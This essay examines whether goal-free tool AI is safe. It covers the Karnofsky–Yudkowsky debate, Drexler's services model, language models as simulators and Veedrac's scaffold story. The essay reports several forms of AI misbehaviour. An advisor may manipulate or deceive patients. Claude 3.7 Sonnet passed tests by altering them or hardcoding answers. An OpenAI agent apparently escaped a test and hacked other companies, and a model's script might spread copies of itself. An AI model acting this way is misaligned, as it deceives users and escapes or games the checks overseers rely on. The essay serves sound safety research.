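# Whether tool-like AI without goals or self-improvement is safe, and what counts as optimisation in a deployed model

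## What a tool-like AI system is and which risks are in question

Tool-like AI, or tool AI, computes an answer, a forecast or a plan, reports it to a person, and leaves every action to that person. An agent chooses and carries out actions itself, over several steps, towards some outcome. A website that lists train times is a tool, while a program that picks a train and buys the ticket is an agent. Since at least 2012, researchers have argued over whether a tool would stay safe if it became as capable as a human expert, or far more capable.

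The best-known version of the contrast between tools and agents comes from Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, in a critique of the Singularity Institute, a research group that wanted to build "Friendly" AI agents. The part on tools, reproduced in the forum post *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* (Karnofsky, 2012), uses Google Maps as its example. The program compares several routes, scores each on factors such as distance and likely traffic, and displays the best. A user who dislikes the route can ignore it or change the settings.

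Karnofsky then wrote the difference as two short programs. Both first calculate which action A would maximise some parameter P, given a fixed set of data D, written A* = argmax P(A, D). The tool then summarises the calculation for the user, including what A* is, what it would probably cause along the way and which other actions score well, while the agent executes A*. IBM's quiz program Watson acted as an agent on *Jeopardy!* by speaking its answers, but it could as easily have listed its top candidates with their scores, as a tool would. Karnofsky concluded that a very capable system would be far safer as a tool.

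An oracle is a similar system that can only answer questions, whether or not it has preferences about its answers. In the discussions Karnofsky was responding to, the word usually meant an agent with its own aims that people were trying to contain in a box, whereas Karnofsky's tool has no aims.

### How developers make and run a text or image model

Programmers can write down a rule for scoring routes, but the rules of a modern text or image generator come from training. The generator is a neural network, made of layers of connected units that each do a simple calculation. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. To set the weights, a training algorithm runs an example through the network, measures the error in the output and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller. The first stage of training takes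 weeks or months and uses billions or trillions of examples, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts.

In that first stage, a text model learns to predict the next word. Given the words so far, the network assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, every token, which may be a piece of a word). Training lowers the average of −log p(next word | words so far), which makes the words that actually came next more probable. The word suggestions above a phone's keyboard use the same idea.

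Developers train many image generators differently, by adding random speckle to captioned pictures and having the network estimate the speckle. To make a birthday card with a dog in a party hat, the software starts from pure speckle and removes it in steps, guided by the caption.

A raw next-word predictor may well follow a question with more questions, so developers train it further. In one method, people compare pairs of answers, such as two drafts of a letter, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they prefer. In another, a program gives a numerical reward when the model gets a sum right or writes code that passes its tests. Researchers call both methods reinforcement learning. Both train the model to produce output that earns approval or reward, rather than to predict the next word in existing text.

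After training, the weights are fixed, and using the model does not change them. If a chatbot brings up last week's conversation, software around the model has stored the text and supplied it again. Developers keep training their products after release, but they ship the result as a new version.

At each step the network produces a list of probabilities for the next word. A separate, simple procedure called sampling picks one word at random, weighted by those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Because the choice is random, the same request for a cat's name can produce "Biscuit" once and "Olive" a minute later. Newer "reasoning" systems generate a long stretch of working before the answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* includes a riddle about a coffee bean that a plain model immediately gets wrong, answering "sugar cube". A reasoning model's working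 goes through a pencil, coffee beans and a candle before it settles on the beans.

A scaffold is ordinary code around a model that calls it repeatedly, gives it tools such as a web browser, and acts on its outputs. Suppose a user wants the cheapest train ticket to York. The model outputs a search request, and the scaffold runs the search and adds the results to the model's input. This repeats until the model outputs an instruction to buy a ticket, which the scaffold carries out. The model may be the same one used in a chat window.

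Both arrangements are in everyday use in late 2026. OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT has about 1.2 billion weekly users, according to *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* (Faisal, 2026). The week that report appeared, OpenAI released Dots, an always-on agent, to paying users around the world. ChatGPT users generate 1.5 billion images a week, according to a company figure in ClawBeat's *OpenAI* (2026). Agents have fewer users. OpenAI's Codex, which began as a programming agent, and ChatGPT for Work together had just over 40 million weekly users in October, according to 新浪科技's *Tibo的Codex翻盘记* (2026). But *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, reports from OpenAI's usage data that the number of active Codex users grew more than fivefold in the first half of the year.

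### Four properties that the word "tool" runs together

Karnofsky's route planner has no goal, takes no action in the world, does not change itself and does one job. Because the stock example has all four properties, an argument that rests on one of them can easily pass for an argument about the rest. They come apart:

| System | No goal | Cannot act | Cannot change itself | Narrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
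| Route planner | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Text predictor (imaginary) whose every output a computer runs as a command, with a script that retrains it each night on the results | Yes, at least to begin with | No | No | No |
| Boxed oracle with preferences, free to rewrite its own code | No | Yes, apart from answering | No | No |
| Chat model with frozen weights in an agent scaffold | No: the user sets one | No | Yes | No |
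| Robot cleaner that redraws its map of the flat after every run | No: a clean floor | No | No, in a small way | Yes |

The robot cleaner example is adapted from one given by a commenter on Karnofsky's text, who also mentioned scripts that check on servers and send an email under certain conditions. Agents in this modest sense were already common in 2012.

Some of the entries are matters of degree. Karnofsky allowed a tool to take a small, fixed set of safe actions to collect data, such as querying a search engine, provided that it proposed any other actions, with reasons, rather than taking them. A chatbot that searches the web when a question requires it is at about this point, already a little more than a program that computes and reports.

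Karnofsky also treated self-improvement as a separate matter. A tool could improve itself for a set number of rounds, then stop and yield a new tool. One commenter described a version in which the program outputs the code it would use to rewrite itself, and nothing happens until a human installs it. Freezing a model's weights does not rule out self-improvement, because an agent with frozen weights can still edit its own scaffold if it has access to the files, or write training code for its successor.

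Narrowness is the property that calls for the most caution, because it may explain much of the safety in the familiar examples. Karnofsky's examples of software that runs safely as a tool were Google Maps, Google Search, Siri, Watson and the chess program Rybka, each of which handles one kind of task. His claim, however, was about artificial general intelligence, a system able to handle nearly any intellectual task. A program with data only on roads and traffic could hardly deceive anyone about anything else, whether or not it had a goal, so its good record is weak evidence about a broad system that also lacks a goal. Today's text models are broad, so the argument that they are safe has to rest mainly on the claims that they have no goal and cannot change themselves. The claim that they cannot act holds only as long as nobody adds a scaffold.

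### What "no utility function" can mean

A utility function assigns a number to every outcome, so that one can describe a system as seeking the outcome with the highest number. For a diner who prefers soup to salad and salad to nothing, the numbers might be 3, 2 and 1. Karnofsky wrote that Google Maps has no utility function that it seeks to maximise, but conceded that an observer could construct one to match what the program does, as one could for any behaviour.

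Any system can be described as maximising some utility function. Let h be everything that has happened to a system so far and a an action open to it. Set U(h, a) = 1 if a is what the system in fact does after h, and U(h, a) = 0 otherwise. The system then gets the highest possible score at every step, whatever it does. The same is true of a creature that just twitches on the ground, an example from AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. A commenter in the forum thread *superintelligence 16 tool ais* gave a utility function for Google Maps that depends only on whether the pixels on the user's screen show the shortest route.

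The construction works because the function can score whole histories, a condition that also appears in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024). If the function can score only what the system ends up holding, it cannot account for some behaviour. Suppose a man pays a penny to swap tea for coffee, another to swap the coffee for cocoa, and a third to swap the cocoa for tea. No set of scores for the three drinks fits these choices, because tea would have to score higher than itself. A function over histories can fit them by giving the highest score to the history in which he makes all three swaps.

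So watching a system cannot establish that it lacks a utility function. The fact that one fits its behaviour is not in itself alarming, since one fits the twitching creature as well. Karnofsky was making a claim about the program's internals, that no single quantity drives all its operations. Google Maps does compute a score, but the score ranks routes, and on Karnofsky's account nothing in the program ranks the effects of showing someone a route. A programmer with the source code can check this claim. Checking it in a trained network means interpreting billions of weights, and researchers still understand the inner workings of these models poorly.

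It is more useful to ask how well a goal predicts behaviour. "It plays to win" predicts a chess program's moves in new positions, whereas the function for the twitching creature predicts nothing because it only lists the twitches. Goal-directedness in this sense is the degree to which the pursuit of some outcome explains a system's behaviour. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) is more sceptical, and argues that neither behaviour nor internal states yield an objective measure of goal-directedness, only a measure of how well some formal model fits the system. The one-line proof does not establish this, since it covers only behaviour and leaves open that some goals predict much better than others.

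### Four kinds of harm

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, distinguishes four ways an AI system can do harm, largely by who, if anyone, has bad intent. Whether the system has a goal is directly relevant to only one of them.

In misuse, the user deliberately directs the system to do damage against the developer's wishes, as when a hacker gets its help with an attack on critical infrastructure. In an honest error, nobody means any harm and the system has no information that harm will follow. Shah and colleagues imagine an AI agent that runs a power grid and burns out a transmission line because it had no record that the line needed maintenance.

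A system is misaligned when its own behaviour steers towards outcomes that its developers and users did not intend. Shah and colleagues define misalignment slightly differently, as harm that the system causes knowingly and against the developer's intent, and they extend "knowingly" to include a bias instilled by training. Their example is a system that gives confident answers that pass human checks, even though it has information that they are false.

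Shah and colleagues call the remaining kind structural risks. These are effects on society at large that arise from interactions among many people, organisations and AI systems, so correcting any one of them would not have prevented the effects. Shah and colleagues add that real cases often mix the kinds of risk and that their list is not complete.

A system can be safe in one of these respects and unsafe in another. A route planner poses almost no risk of misalignment, but it can still send a lorry towards a bridge that is too low for it, and a burglar can use it to plan a getaway. If every driver in a city uses the same planner, it may fill a quiet street with traffic even though each suggestion was good for the driver who received it. Chat models can also cause harm without having goals, and the stakes are higher. They invent facts, and in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new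 models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts both unreliable answers and loss of human control under one heading, malfunctions. That grouping is too coarse for a dispute about tool AI, since a defender of tool AI can grant that a chatbot will keep making things up and still deny that it will ever work against its users. The two risks also call for different remedies. Shah and colleagues expect severe harm from mistakes to be much less likely than severe harm from misuse or misalignment, because ordinary testing and safety engineering work well when there is no adversary. If a system without goals really has no reason to mislead its testers, then its own failures, unlike misuse by its users, are of the kind that engineers already know how to reduce.

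## The case that a system without goals is safe

### Why a tool would have no reason to deceive

Karnofsky's claim that a tool would not mislead anyone rests on what its two steps compute. The first step finds the action A that maximises P, based on the data D. Finding the option with the highest score differs from acting to raise the score, though the two can sound alike. For example, a route planner set to minimise travel time picks the fastest route available. It does nothing to clear the traffic, so if every route is slow, it displays a slow one. The second step presents the calculation in a readable form and does not score how the reader reacts.

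To produce a deceptive report, the program would have to consider several possible reports, predict the user's response to each, and choose a false one because the response would serve a further end. The tool makes no such comparisons, though an agent that scores outcomes in the world may, since its reports are among its actions. In *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, Karnofsky called it a category error to describe a program of this kind as "wanting" something. He expected tools to make mistakes, such as misreading a question and ranking the wrong answer first, but saw no reason to expect deception.

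The argument is appealing largely because it does not weaken as the system improves. A more capable tool searches more actions and predicts their results more accurately, but this does not give it a preference about what the user does next. Karnofsky thought a tool could even take over much of the Singularity Institute's work. Designers who wanted to build an agent could first use the tool to test the agent's utility function safely.

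Karnofsky had first sketched the idea in a 2011 discussion with Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, according to *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern's reply to it. He regarded tools as the natural default, because practically all existing software can run as one, and he complained that the Institute's literature assumed agency without arguing for it. A paper by Omohundro, to which he had often been referred, defined an AI as a system with goals that it tries to accomplish by acting in the world, which made every AI an agent by definition. *Computers Don't Want* (2025), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, raises a similar doubt about Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The post grants that a crafty AI bent on destroying humanity could do so, but questions whether anyone should reason about AI as though it had preferences.

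### Data collection and the race for power

Karnofsky had encountered the objection that a system needs data to score its options, and that collecting data is an action. For example, a tool asked which of two drugs works better might get a more precise estimate by trying both on patients. He answered that a tool would only propose such a trial, and people would review the proposal. They could stop reviewing particular kinds of request, one domain at a time, once experience had shown that those requests were harmless.

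This deals with the unauthorised experiment. But the last part of the answer describes how a tool could become an agent through small steps, each reasonable at the time.

Others had told Karnofsky that developers would build agents anyway, to gain power before their rivals did. He replied that even if this was true, it did not support the Institute's research programme. He argued that anyone who launches an untested agent out of short-sighted greed is already ignoring conventional wisdom about safety, and would be unlikely to slow down and apply a theory of friendly goals. He thought the right response would be security measures that stop people from launching unsafe agents. This is a fair reply to the Institute, but even if Karnofsky is right that tools are safe, their safety protects the world only as far as those measures work.

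### Drexler's services

Karnofsky had said little about how tools could do everything people hope to get from a general intelligence. Drexler (2019) described in detail how they could in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a technical report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. He called his model Comprehensive AI Services. A service, as LessWrong's *AI Services (CAIS)* defines it, delivers bounded results for some task, using bounded resources in bounded time. It differs from an agent that pursues an open-ended goal indefinitely.

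Drexler's main example of a safe service is translation, a narrow job that can require broad knowledge. An excellent translator of physics papers needs to know a lot of physics, and a translator of novels needs to know a lot about people, but neither needs to do anything except turn one text into another.

A collection of services can be general because developing a new service is also a service. If a hospital wants software to read an unusual kind of scan, one system can gather labelled scans, another can propose network designs, a third can run the training and a fourth can test the result. Each stops when its part is done. If such development services covered enough of the work, the collection could learn to do nearly anything, although no single system in it would have that ability or any lasting aim. In a 2018 talk at the EA Global conference, Drexler said that agents "are not central,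 they are products".

In Drexler's account, AI can progress rapidly without a self-improving agent. Systems that automate AI research can speed up the development of better systems without any program rewriting itself. Drexler also argues that these systems need not add up to a single agent, because a system composed of rational agents need not maximise any utility function, even if each part does. For example, a town's baker and its two rival plumbers all have aims, but the town as a whole isn't trying to maximise a utility function.

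Advice is a harder case than translation, because good advice changes what people do. Drexler distinguishes two ways to optimise it. Suppose first that a system ranks messages by how well things turn out after it sends them. The score of a message m is then

S(m) = Σ Pr(a | m) · V(a),

where the sum runs over the actions a that the client might take and V(a) is the value of the result. Say that taking up exercise is worth 10 to a patient and doing nothing is worth 0. An honest message persuades 30% of patients and scores 3. A message that exaggerates the danger persuades 80% and scores 8, so the system favours exaggeration. Now suppose that the system ranks actions by V(a), on the assumption that the client takes them. Exercise scores 10 whatever the wording, and exaggeration gains nothing.

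A commenter on Karnofsky's text had noticed the same ambiguity in 2012. "Calculate which action would maximise P" can mean predicting what happens if humans carry out the action, or what happens if the program outputs it. Only the first reading gives the harmless tool that Karnofsky described, so his argument requires that reading, but his two-line program does not specify it. Drexler thought that developers could meet this requirement, but that competition might favour systems that produce "perversely appealing messages".

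Drexler lists "ample risks" in a world of AI services, including services that empower bad actors, services that people find addictive, and services that make dangerous agents easier to build. But he argues that people can have the benefits of very advanced AI without a unified agent, so anyone who builds one takes a risk for little gain. Events have only partly borne this out. Drexler expected specialised systems for specialised jobs, whereas a single language model now translates, summarises and writes code. An individual request to such a model can still be a bounded service, but an assistant that runs all day on its user's behalf fits that description much less well.

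### Language models as simulators

The question also takes a new form with language models, because nobody gives them a parameter P or a planning step. Early writers on AI risk sorted advanced systems into agents, oracles and genies (systems that carry out an order and then wait for the next). The pseudonymous writer Janus argued in the September 2022 essay *Simulators* that language models are none of these, according to the blog Astral Codex Ten.

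Janus describes a model trained to predict text as a simulator. It has learned how many kinds of text continue, and it generates whatever characters fit the text so far. These characters have goals, but the network that generates them may have none. Given the record of a chess game, it predicts White's move and then Black's, without favouring either side. If the record suggests that Black is a beginner, the best prediction is often a bad move. In a story about a burglary, the same network produces a clever plan for the thief and another for the detective.

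The reason to think a language model has no goals comes from the first stage of its training, in which it learns to predict text. An agent that aimed to predict text accurately would have an incentive to make text more predictable, perhaps by steering conversations towards clichés, and to prevent anyone from switching it off. But the training text already exists and nobody adds the network's guesses to it, so a guess that would have made later words easier to predict scores no better. This kind of training gives the network no practice in influencing its surroundings and no reward for doing so.

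This argument applies more broadly than the comparison with Google Maps, since it covers a system with very broad knowledge. It is also less direct than reading a program's code, because it shows only that nothing rewarded a goal, and one could still have formed. Yoshua Bengio's proposed Scientist AI is an attempt to design a system so that it has no goals.

A network without goals can still write text as dangerous as an agent's. A post on Astral Codex Ten describes a hypothetical version of the language model GPT-3 that predicts text perfectly. Given the opening of a paper that solves the problem of making AI safe, it would complete the paper. Given a description of the present state of the world and a request for the actions that a malevolent superintelligent agent took next, it would list exactly what such an agent would do. The predictor therefore contains an accurate model of the agent,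 and anyone who connects its output to a device that carries out the actions has, in effect, built the agent. According to the post, this is less bad than many imagined scenarios because the predictor is not trying to make the connection itself.

How reassuring that is depends on who chooses the prompt and what happens to the output. If a person reads the output, someone has to request a harmful plan and then someone has to carry it out, so the danger is mostly misuse. In a scaffold, software already turns the output into actions. The user doesn't have to request a harmful plan either, because betrayal is a likely continuation if the text so far resembles a story in which a machine turns on its makers.

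Today's products are also no longer pure predictors, because the reinforcement learning that follows the first stage of training rewards outputs for their effects. The simulator argument applies most clearly to the raw predictor, which few people use directly, and covers little of what the later training adds.

### Who argues for tools now

Drexler still holds to the original claim. *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* (Drexler, November 2025) traces the contrary intuition to the fact that every intelligence people have known came from biological evolution. However, the best-known campaigners for tool AI define it by control and put less weight on the absence of goals.

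In *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre (2025), who heads the non-profit Future of Life Institute, describes artificial general intelligence as the combination of high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. He wants governments to prevent that combination at or above the level of the best humans, while still permitting tool AI. His proposals include hard caps on the computing power used to train and run AI, and strict liability for developers of systems that combine all three properties.

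The permitted class includes an auction-bidding bot that acts on its own but is neither general nor very capable. Karnofsky would have called this bot an agent. The class also includes "smart and general passive 'oracles'", the nearest thing to Karnofsky's tool. But *Engineering the future*, the chapter of Keep The Future Human on what to build, puts any system with two of the three properties in a higher-risk group that will take major efforts to manage. So for Aguirre, passivity lowers the risk of a smart, general system without making it safe. In his comparison of "a chainsaw, versus a pet tiger", being a tool means only that a system is not inherently unsafe.

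Aguirre argues that for a system to be safe, people should make the important decisions, and any autonomous part should come with a stated probability of failure and a reason to believe it. The best reason would be a mathematical proof, for example that a human can always shut the program down. Engineers can already prove simple properties of short programs, but Aguirre calls extending this to AI itself "very ambitious".

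Aguirre describes tool AI as "(probably, in principle) manageable", at least while it stays comparable in power to the most advanced systems of March 2025. Developers have since built considerably more powerful systems, so by his own condition someone needs to reassess whether tool AI is manageable.

Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who co-founded the Future of Life Institute with Aguirre, makes a similar case. He gave a talk, posted in December 2024, titled *Why we should build Tool AI, not AGI* (Tegmark, 2024). At a technology conference the next year, he described controllable tools as systems with one or two of three "superpowers", according to Web Summit's summary, *The 95% AI*. These are much the same as Aguirre's three properties, and the examples include self-driving cars and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. In another talk, *Provably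 Safe AI*, he mentioned curing cancer and travelling to the stars, and said that "we can do so much of that with controllable tool AI".

Tegmark put more emphasis on goals in July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that an experimental agent had broken out of a test and hacked into other companies. In the Democracy Now! interview *Less Regulated Than Sandwiches*, he said that "passive chatbots that just sit there and answer questions" were "so yesterday", and that the concern now was systems with goals of their own that they could pursue. His contrast between passive and goal-pursuing systems is close to Karnofsky's. It also suggests that the case for passive systems, however good, applies to less and less of what the leading companies are building.

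The campaign has widened this year. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), published in March, opposes a "race to replace" people. *A Better Path*, a set of proposals for putting the declaration into practice, followed on 12 May. According to the launch text, reposted by Donline (2026), a blog that signed the declaration, the proposals include market incentives for "controllable tools over autonomous agents" and a vision of tool AI that is "capable, economically competitive, and under genuine human control". In *Why We Should Build AI Tools, Not AI Replacements*, a Future of Life Institute podcast episode about the proposals, Aguirre adds liability, limits on access and external guardrails. Many of these measures would be unnecessary if tools were safe and competitive without help.

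### What the argument has to assume

Karnofsky's conclusion requires that programmers can separate scoring actions from executing them. He suspected, without great confidence, that intelligence always works by listing possible actions and scoring them before taking any. If so, a programmer could leave out the instruction to act. Nobody writes those steps into a language model, but its output is still separate from action, because the network only produces text and something else has to act on it.

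The line between scoring and reporting is harder to find in a language model. Karnofsky's tool summarises its actual calculation, but a language model's explanation of why it recommends a plan is more generated text, which may not match the computation that produced the plan. Karnofsky allowed that some routes to general AI might rule out a tool mode, such as a "black box" emulation of a human mind. A trained network's opacity makes it more like that emulation than like Google Maps.

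The report also has to be honest. A route planner's display is honest because a programmer wrote it to show the result, however the user might react. But when developers train a model on people's ratings, they score its reports by how people react, and a confident or flattering answer may score higher than a true one. Training then reintroduces the comparison between possible reports that Karnofsky's second step leaves out. Drexler's remedy is competition, with some systems proposing answers and others looking for flaws. He considered collusion among them fragile and easy to disrupt. The remedy is most convincing where a critic can demonstrate the flaw, as with an error in a proof, and less so where the critic has the same training and blind spots as the system that proposed the answer.

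Finally, people must be able to judge what they are reading. In *Tools versus agents*, an AI asked to prevent human suffering produces two plans. One is to kill all humans, and the other is to cure all diseases and make everyone young and immortal. Anyone can choose between those, but a plan for a new industrial process might have thousands of consequences. A readable summary can include only a few, so whoever designs it needs a good idea of which ones people would care about. Yudkowsky replied to the tool proposal that a powerful plan can be dangerous whoever carries it out, and this objection applies most strongly to the assumption that people can judge the plan. One commenter on Karnofsky's text made the same point with a joke in which a tool works out how to bring peace on earth and asks the user to press Enter. Two years later the only sound is crickets, which implies that the plan killed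 everyone.

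## The case that powerful search is dangerous whoever carries out the plan

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute, replied to Karnofsky the same year in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (Yudkowsky, 2012). He argued that a powerful planner would work in much the same way internally whether it displayed its plans or carried them out, so its designers would face most of the same problems. He also objected that an English instruction such as "just make suggestions" does not specify a design. He did not claim that a tool would be as dangerous as an agent, and he left open whether a tool might turn out to be the best design.

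### Four parts that the program leaves unexplained

Karnofsky had written out a longer version of his program in the discussion with Tallinn. Simplified, it runs:

```
score = what_the_user_wants(request)
for each possible action:
    outcome = predict(action, data)
    keep the action if score(outcome) is the best so far
report(the action kept)
```

Yudkowsky called four parts of the program "magical", meaning that nobody has specified how they work. The program has to understand what the user wants, predict what each action would lead to, find a good action without trying them all, and explain the result to the user.

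The planning part shows what the short program hides. Even a route planner cannot try every route. It might instead use A* search, which keeps extending whichever partial route n has the lowest value of

f(n) = g(n) + w · h(n),

where g(n) is the travel time so far and h(n) is an estimate of the time remaining. If w = 1 and the estimate is never too high, the method finds the fastest route. A larger w usually speeds up the search, but then the method guarantees only a route that takes at most w times as long as the best one. If the best route takes 60 minutes and w is 1.5, the planner may return any route of up to 90 minutes, and which one it returns depends on details of the algorithm. Yudkowsky expected the same of a general planner. Its answer would depend on the score and also on which plans its method happened to find easily, so a programmer who had read and approved the score would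 still not know what kind of plan to expect.

Predicting perfectly what a plan will do does not make a good plan easy to find. Anyone can work out what a sequence of turns does to a Rubik's cube, yet researchers took about 30 years to find a method that solves every position in 20 moves or fewer. They did it by studying the structure of the puzzle and writing new kinds of program. Yudkowsky inferred that a planner able to beat humanity's best solutions would also have to do original research and write its own code.

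Commenters objected that he was describing a small subset of tools. Google Maps plans routes without doing any research, and nobody had shown that it was secretly an agent. Theorem-proving programs had already found results that people had not, also without anything like human research. The objection is sound for narrow tools, but Karnofsky had told Tallinn that his planner need not be narrow, and he imagined asking it how to develop superweapons. To answer that, a planner has to search very widely.

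### When the explanation is itself a choice

Yudkowsky's best-known example, which he adapted from a commenter, is about the report that the program produces in its last line. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program reports that death is almost certainly near and unavoidable. The patient despairs and dies by suicide, which eliminates the disease at no cost.

This can happen if the program chooses its answer by predicting the effect on the reader. Designers might score that effect in several ways. Suppose a course of tablets cures seven in ten patients but makes everyone who takes it feel wretched for a month.

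If the score is the accuracy of the patient's beliefs, the forecast of death scores very high, because believing it makes it come true. The honest odds score lower because they leave the patient unsure of recovering.

If the program scores answers by their effect on the patient's health, a false answer can score highest, as exaggeration did in the exercise example, because more patients will take the tablets if they hear that the tablets never fail. The program's measure of a good outcome may also differ from the patient's, and then the lie promotes an outcome the patient would reject.

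If answers are scored by the patient's happiness, the highest-scoring answer may persuade the patient to take a euphoric drug and forget about the disease.

Yudkowsky did not say that any one of these failures was certain. Drexler's later remedy, ranking actions instead of messages, removes the incentive to lie about the tablets but does not settle how the program should word its answer.

Karnofsky's own remedy was to keep scores out of the wording. In the comments under the reply, he proposed a procedure based on AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power. A program would calculate the best policy, then use fixed methods to print it in readable form and answer questions about its likely effects. It would contain no code for carrying out the policy. People would examine the output, adjust the program until the policy looked safe and desirable,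 and then carry out that policy by other means.

Yudkowsky replied that AIXI could not fill this role. It scores only its own sense data, such as the signal from a camera, and predicts that data by combining a vast number of programs whose inner workings mean nothing to a human, so a fixed printing method would have nothing readable to print. He also doubted that any fixed method could answer "What will the effects be?", since it would have to pick out the effects that people care about. For example, two plans might both rescue a grandmother from a burning house, while only one saves her music collection. A program that does not account for the value of music may not report that difference.

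Karnofsky answered that ordinary software had overcome this problem many times. Nobody could understand a printout of Google Maps' calculations, but the map on the screen makes the result clear, and developers improve such displays by trying them. Yudkowsky's counterexample was the winning entry in a contest to predict which films Netflix customers would like. It blended 107 algorithms, and he thought its reasons for a recommendation would be much harder to extract. Today's language models are opaque too, but their developers have not waited for a theory of safe goals. They build a system, test it and adjust it, much as Karnofsky recommended.

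### Whether people can check the plan

An honest explanation may still be useless to the reader. Suppose IBM's chess program Deep Blue recommends a pawn move and the user asks why. The true answer is a tree of billions of possible continuations, each ending in a position that the program has rated by formula. Or suppose a planner supplies a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer. Biologists could not confirm by thought alone that the protein would fold into the promised shape, let alone cure anyone. Yudkowsky expected users who had taken a dozen such answers on trust to demand plans that people can understand. The designers would then add understanding to the score, which brings back the problem of the patient and the tablets.

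Yudkowsky's later essay *AGI Ruin*, which MIRI (the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, formerly the Singularity Institute) last updated in May 2025, goes further. It argues that plans act on a world that people only partly understand, and that a plan people could not have devised is likely to exploit facts they do not know. Someone from the thirteenth century could study the design of an air conditioner and still not see why the air comes out cold. Yudkowsky concludes that no output is both powerful enough to save the world and simple enough for people to check before acting on it.

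Critics answer that checking is far easier than producing in almost every field of research. Recognising a good paper takes less skill than writing one, and a buyer can test a computer chip without being able to design it. One exception is Alfred Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem, which concerns the number of colours a map needs. Mathematicians accepted the proof for eleven years before one of them found the flaw.

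Plans are hardest to check when whoever wrote them is trying to deceive the checker. A lack of goals should help here, because a tool without goals wouldn't try to hide flaws. It helps less if developers select plans for approval. Someone who generates a thousand plans and keeps the one reviewers like best will tend to keep plans whose flaws reviewers miss, even if nobody intended this. How much this matters depends on how often plans that look good are actually bad. A firm that cares only whether buyers think its chips are useful will usually make useful chips, because buyers can test them, but they can test much less of a plan to restructure an economy.

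Some AI results are now easy to check even though nobody could read them. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, which he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The next day, the communities that maintain Lean and its library Mathlib certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Sutherland (2026) recorded in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that one independent checker accepted the whole proof in less than 28 minutes. The result does not depend on trusting the proof's author, human or machine, so the theorem would be just as true if a hostile superintelligence had written those lines and the same checks had passed.

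People still had to check that the theorem was the Riemann hypothesis, which they could do because the statement is short, Mathlib already contained it, and experts had vetted it. No such statement exists for advice about the world. To check a plan for a new chemical plant in the same way, engineers would need a complete statement of what everyone wants from it, plus exact rules for how pipes, rivers and managers behave. Those are the first two of Yudkowsky's unexplained parts. A commenter on his reply noted that proofs can fall short even for machines. Cryptographers have proved encryption schemes secure, and attackers have still recovered the keys by timing how long a real chip takes to run the code.

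Software falls somewhere in between, since automatic tests check a program quickly but cover only what someone thought to test. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, cites an example from Anthropic's evaluations in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes passed programming tests by returning the expected values directly, or by changing the tests, without solving the general problem.

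People can check most advice by running a trial. A hospital can try a new drug on a hundred patients without understanding why it works. So people can sometimes safely use a plan they do not understand. Yudkowsky's argument applies only to plans that people cannot try on a small scale or reverse, and to effects that appear after the trial has ended.

### A question-answering model that returns an agent

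Yudkowsky's planner searches through actions, but *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* (Veedrac, 2022) argues that a system can be dangerous even if it does not search when it answers. The pseudonymous writer Veedrac imagines a text predictor with excellent intuition, no wants and no memory from one run to the next. Each run amounts to perhaps ten seconds of human thought.

The model's owner asks for the best way to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow. The model suggests buying them online. The owner asks for a better way, and the model returns a short script. The script prompts the model for a list of ideas, prompts it again for code to carry out each idea, and runs all the code. Together, the script and the model form a simple agent. The model could produce that answer without a hidden wish to act, using only the information that language models can write programs and that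 such a script would probably get more paperclips.

In the story, the owner reads the script and decides not to run it. Veedrac then describes what might have happened if the script had run. It might have crashed or placed a dozen unwanted orders. Or one copy of the model might have detected that the copies were poorly coordinated and written a better version of the script, which started more copies, until a self-improving system had spread across the owner's computers. The model itself would be no more capable than before, so all the danger would come from the programs around it.

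Forbidding the model to call itself does not help much, because it can recommend calling a different model. Even if the owner asks only for advice on running a factory, the advice may lead to self-replicating machines that could kill everyone if someone sent them the wrong instructions. Veedrac argues that very good answers to general questions make dangerous things achievable, and that building an agent is often a very good answer. The "tiger" in the title is how good the answers are, and agents are only the way this causes damage.

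The opening of the story is now ordinary, since scaffolds are scripts of this kind and programmers write them every day with a model's help. The later stages are much less well supported. They require each generation of scripts to improve the system faster than errors build up, and Veedrac describes this happening without showing that it would. Some commenters complained that the post presents an intuition as an argument. Another pointed out that an extremely precise measurement is highly optimised but harmless, because it is only a number on paper. Someone replied that "get lots of paperclips" leaves far more room for choice than a measurement does. On that view, much of the danger comes from how broad the question is.

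Veedrac concedes that the story also favours tools in one respect, because it is easier to hold back without an agent. The owner stayed safe by reading a few lines of code and not running them. That protection works only if a person reads the output and the harm is visible in it.

### Whether skill at long tasks brings goals with it

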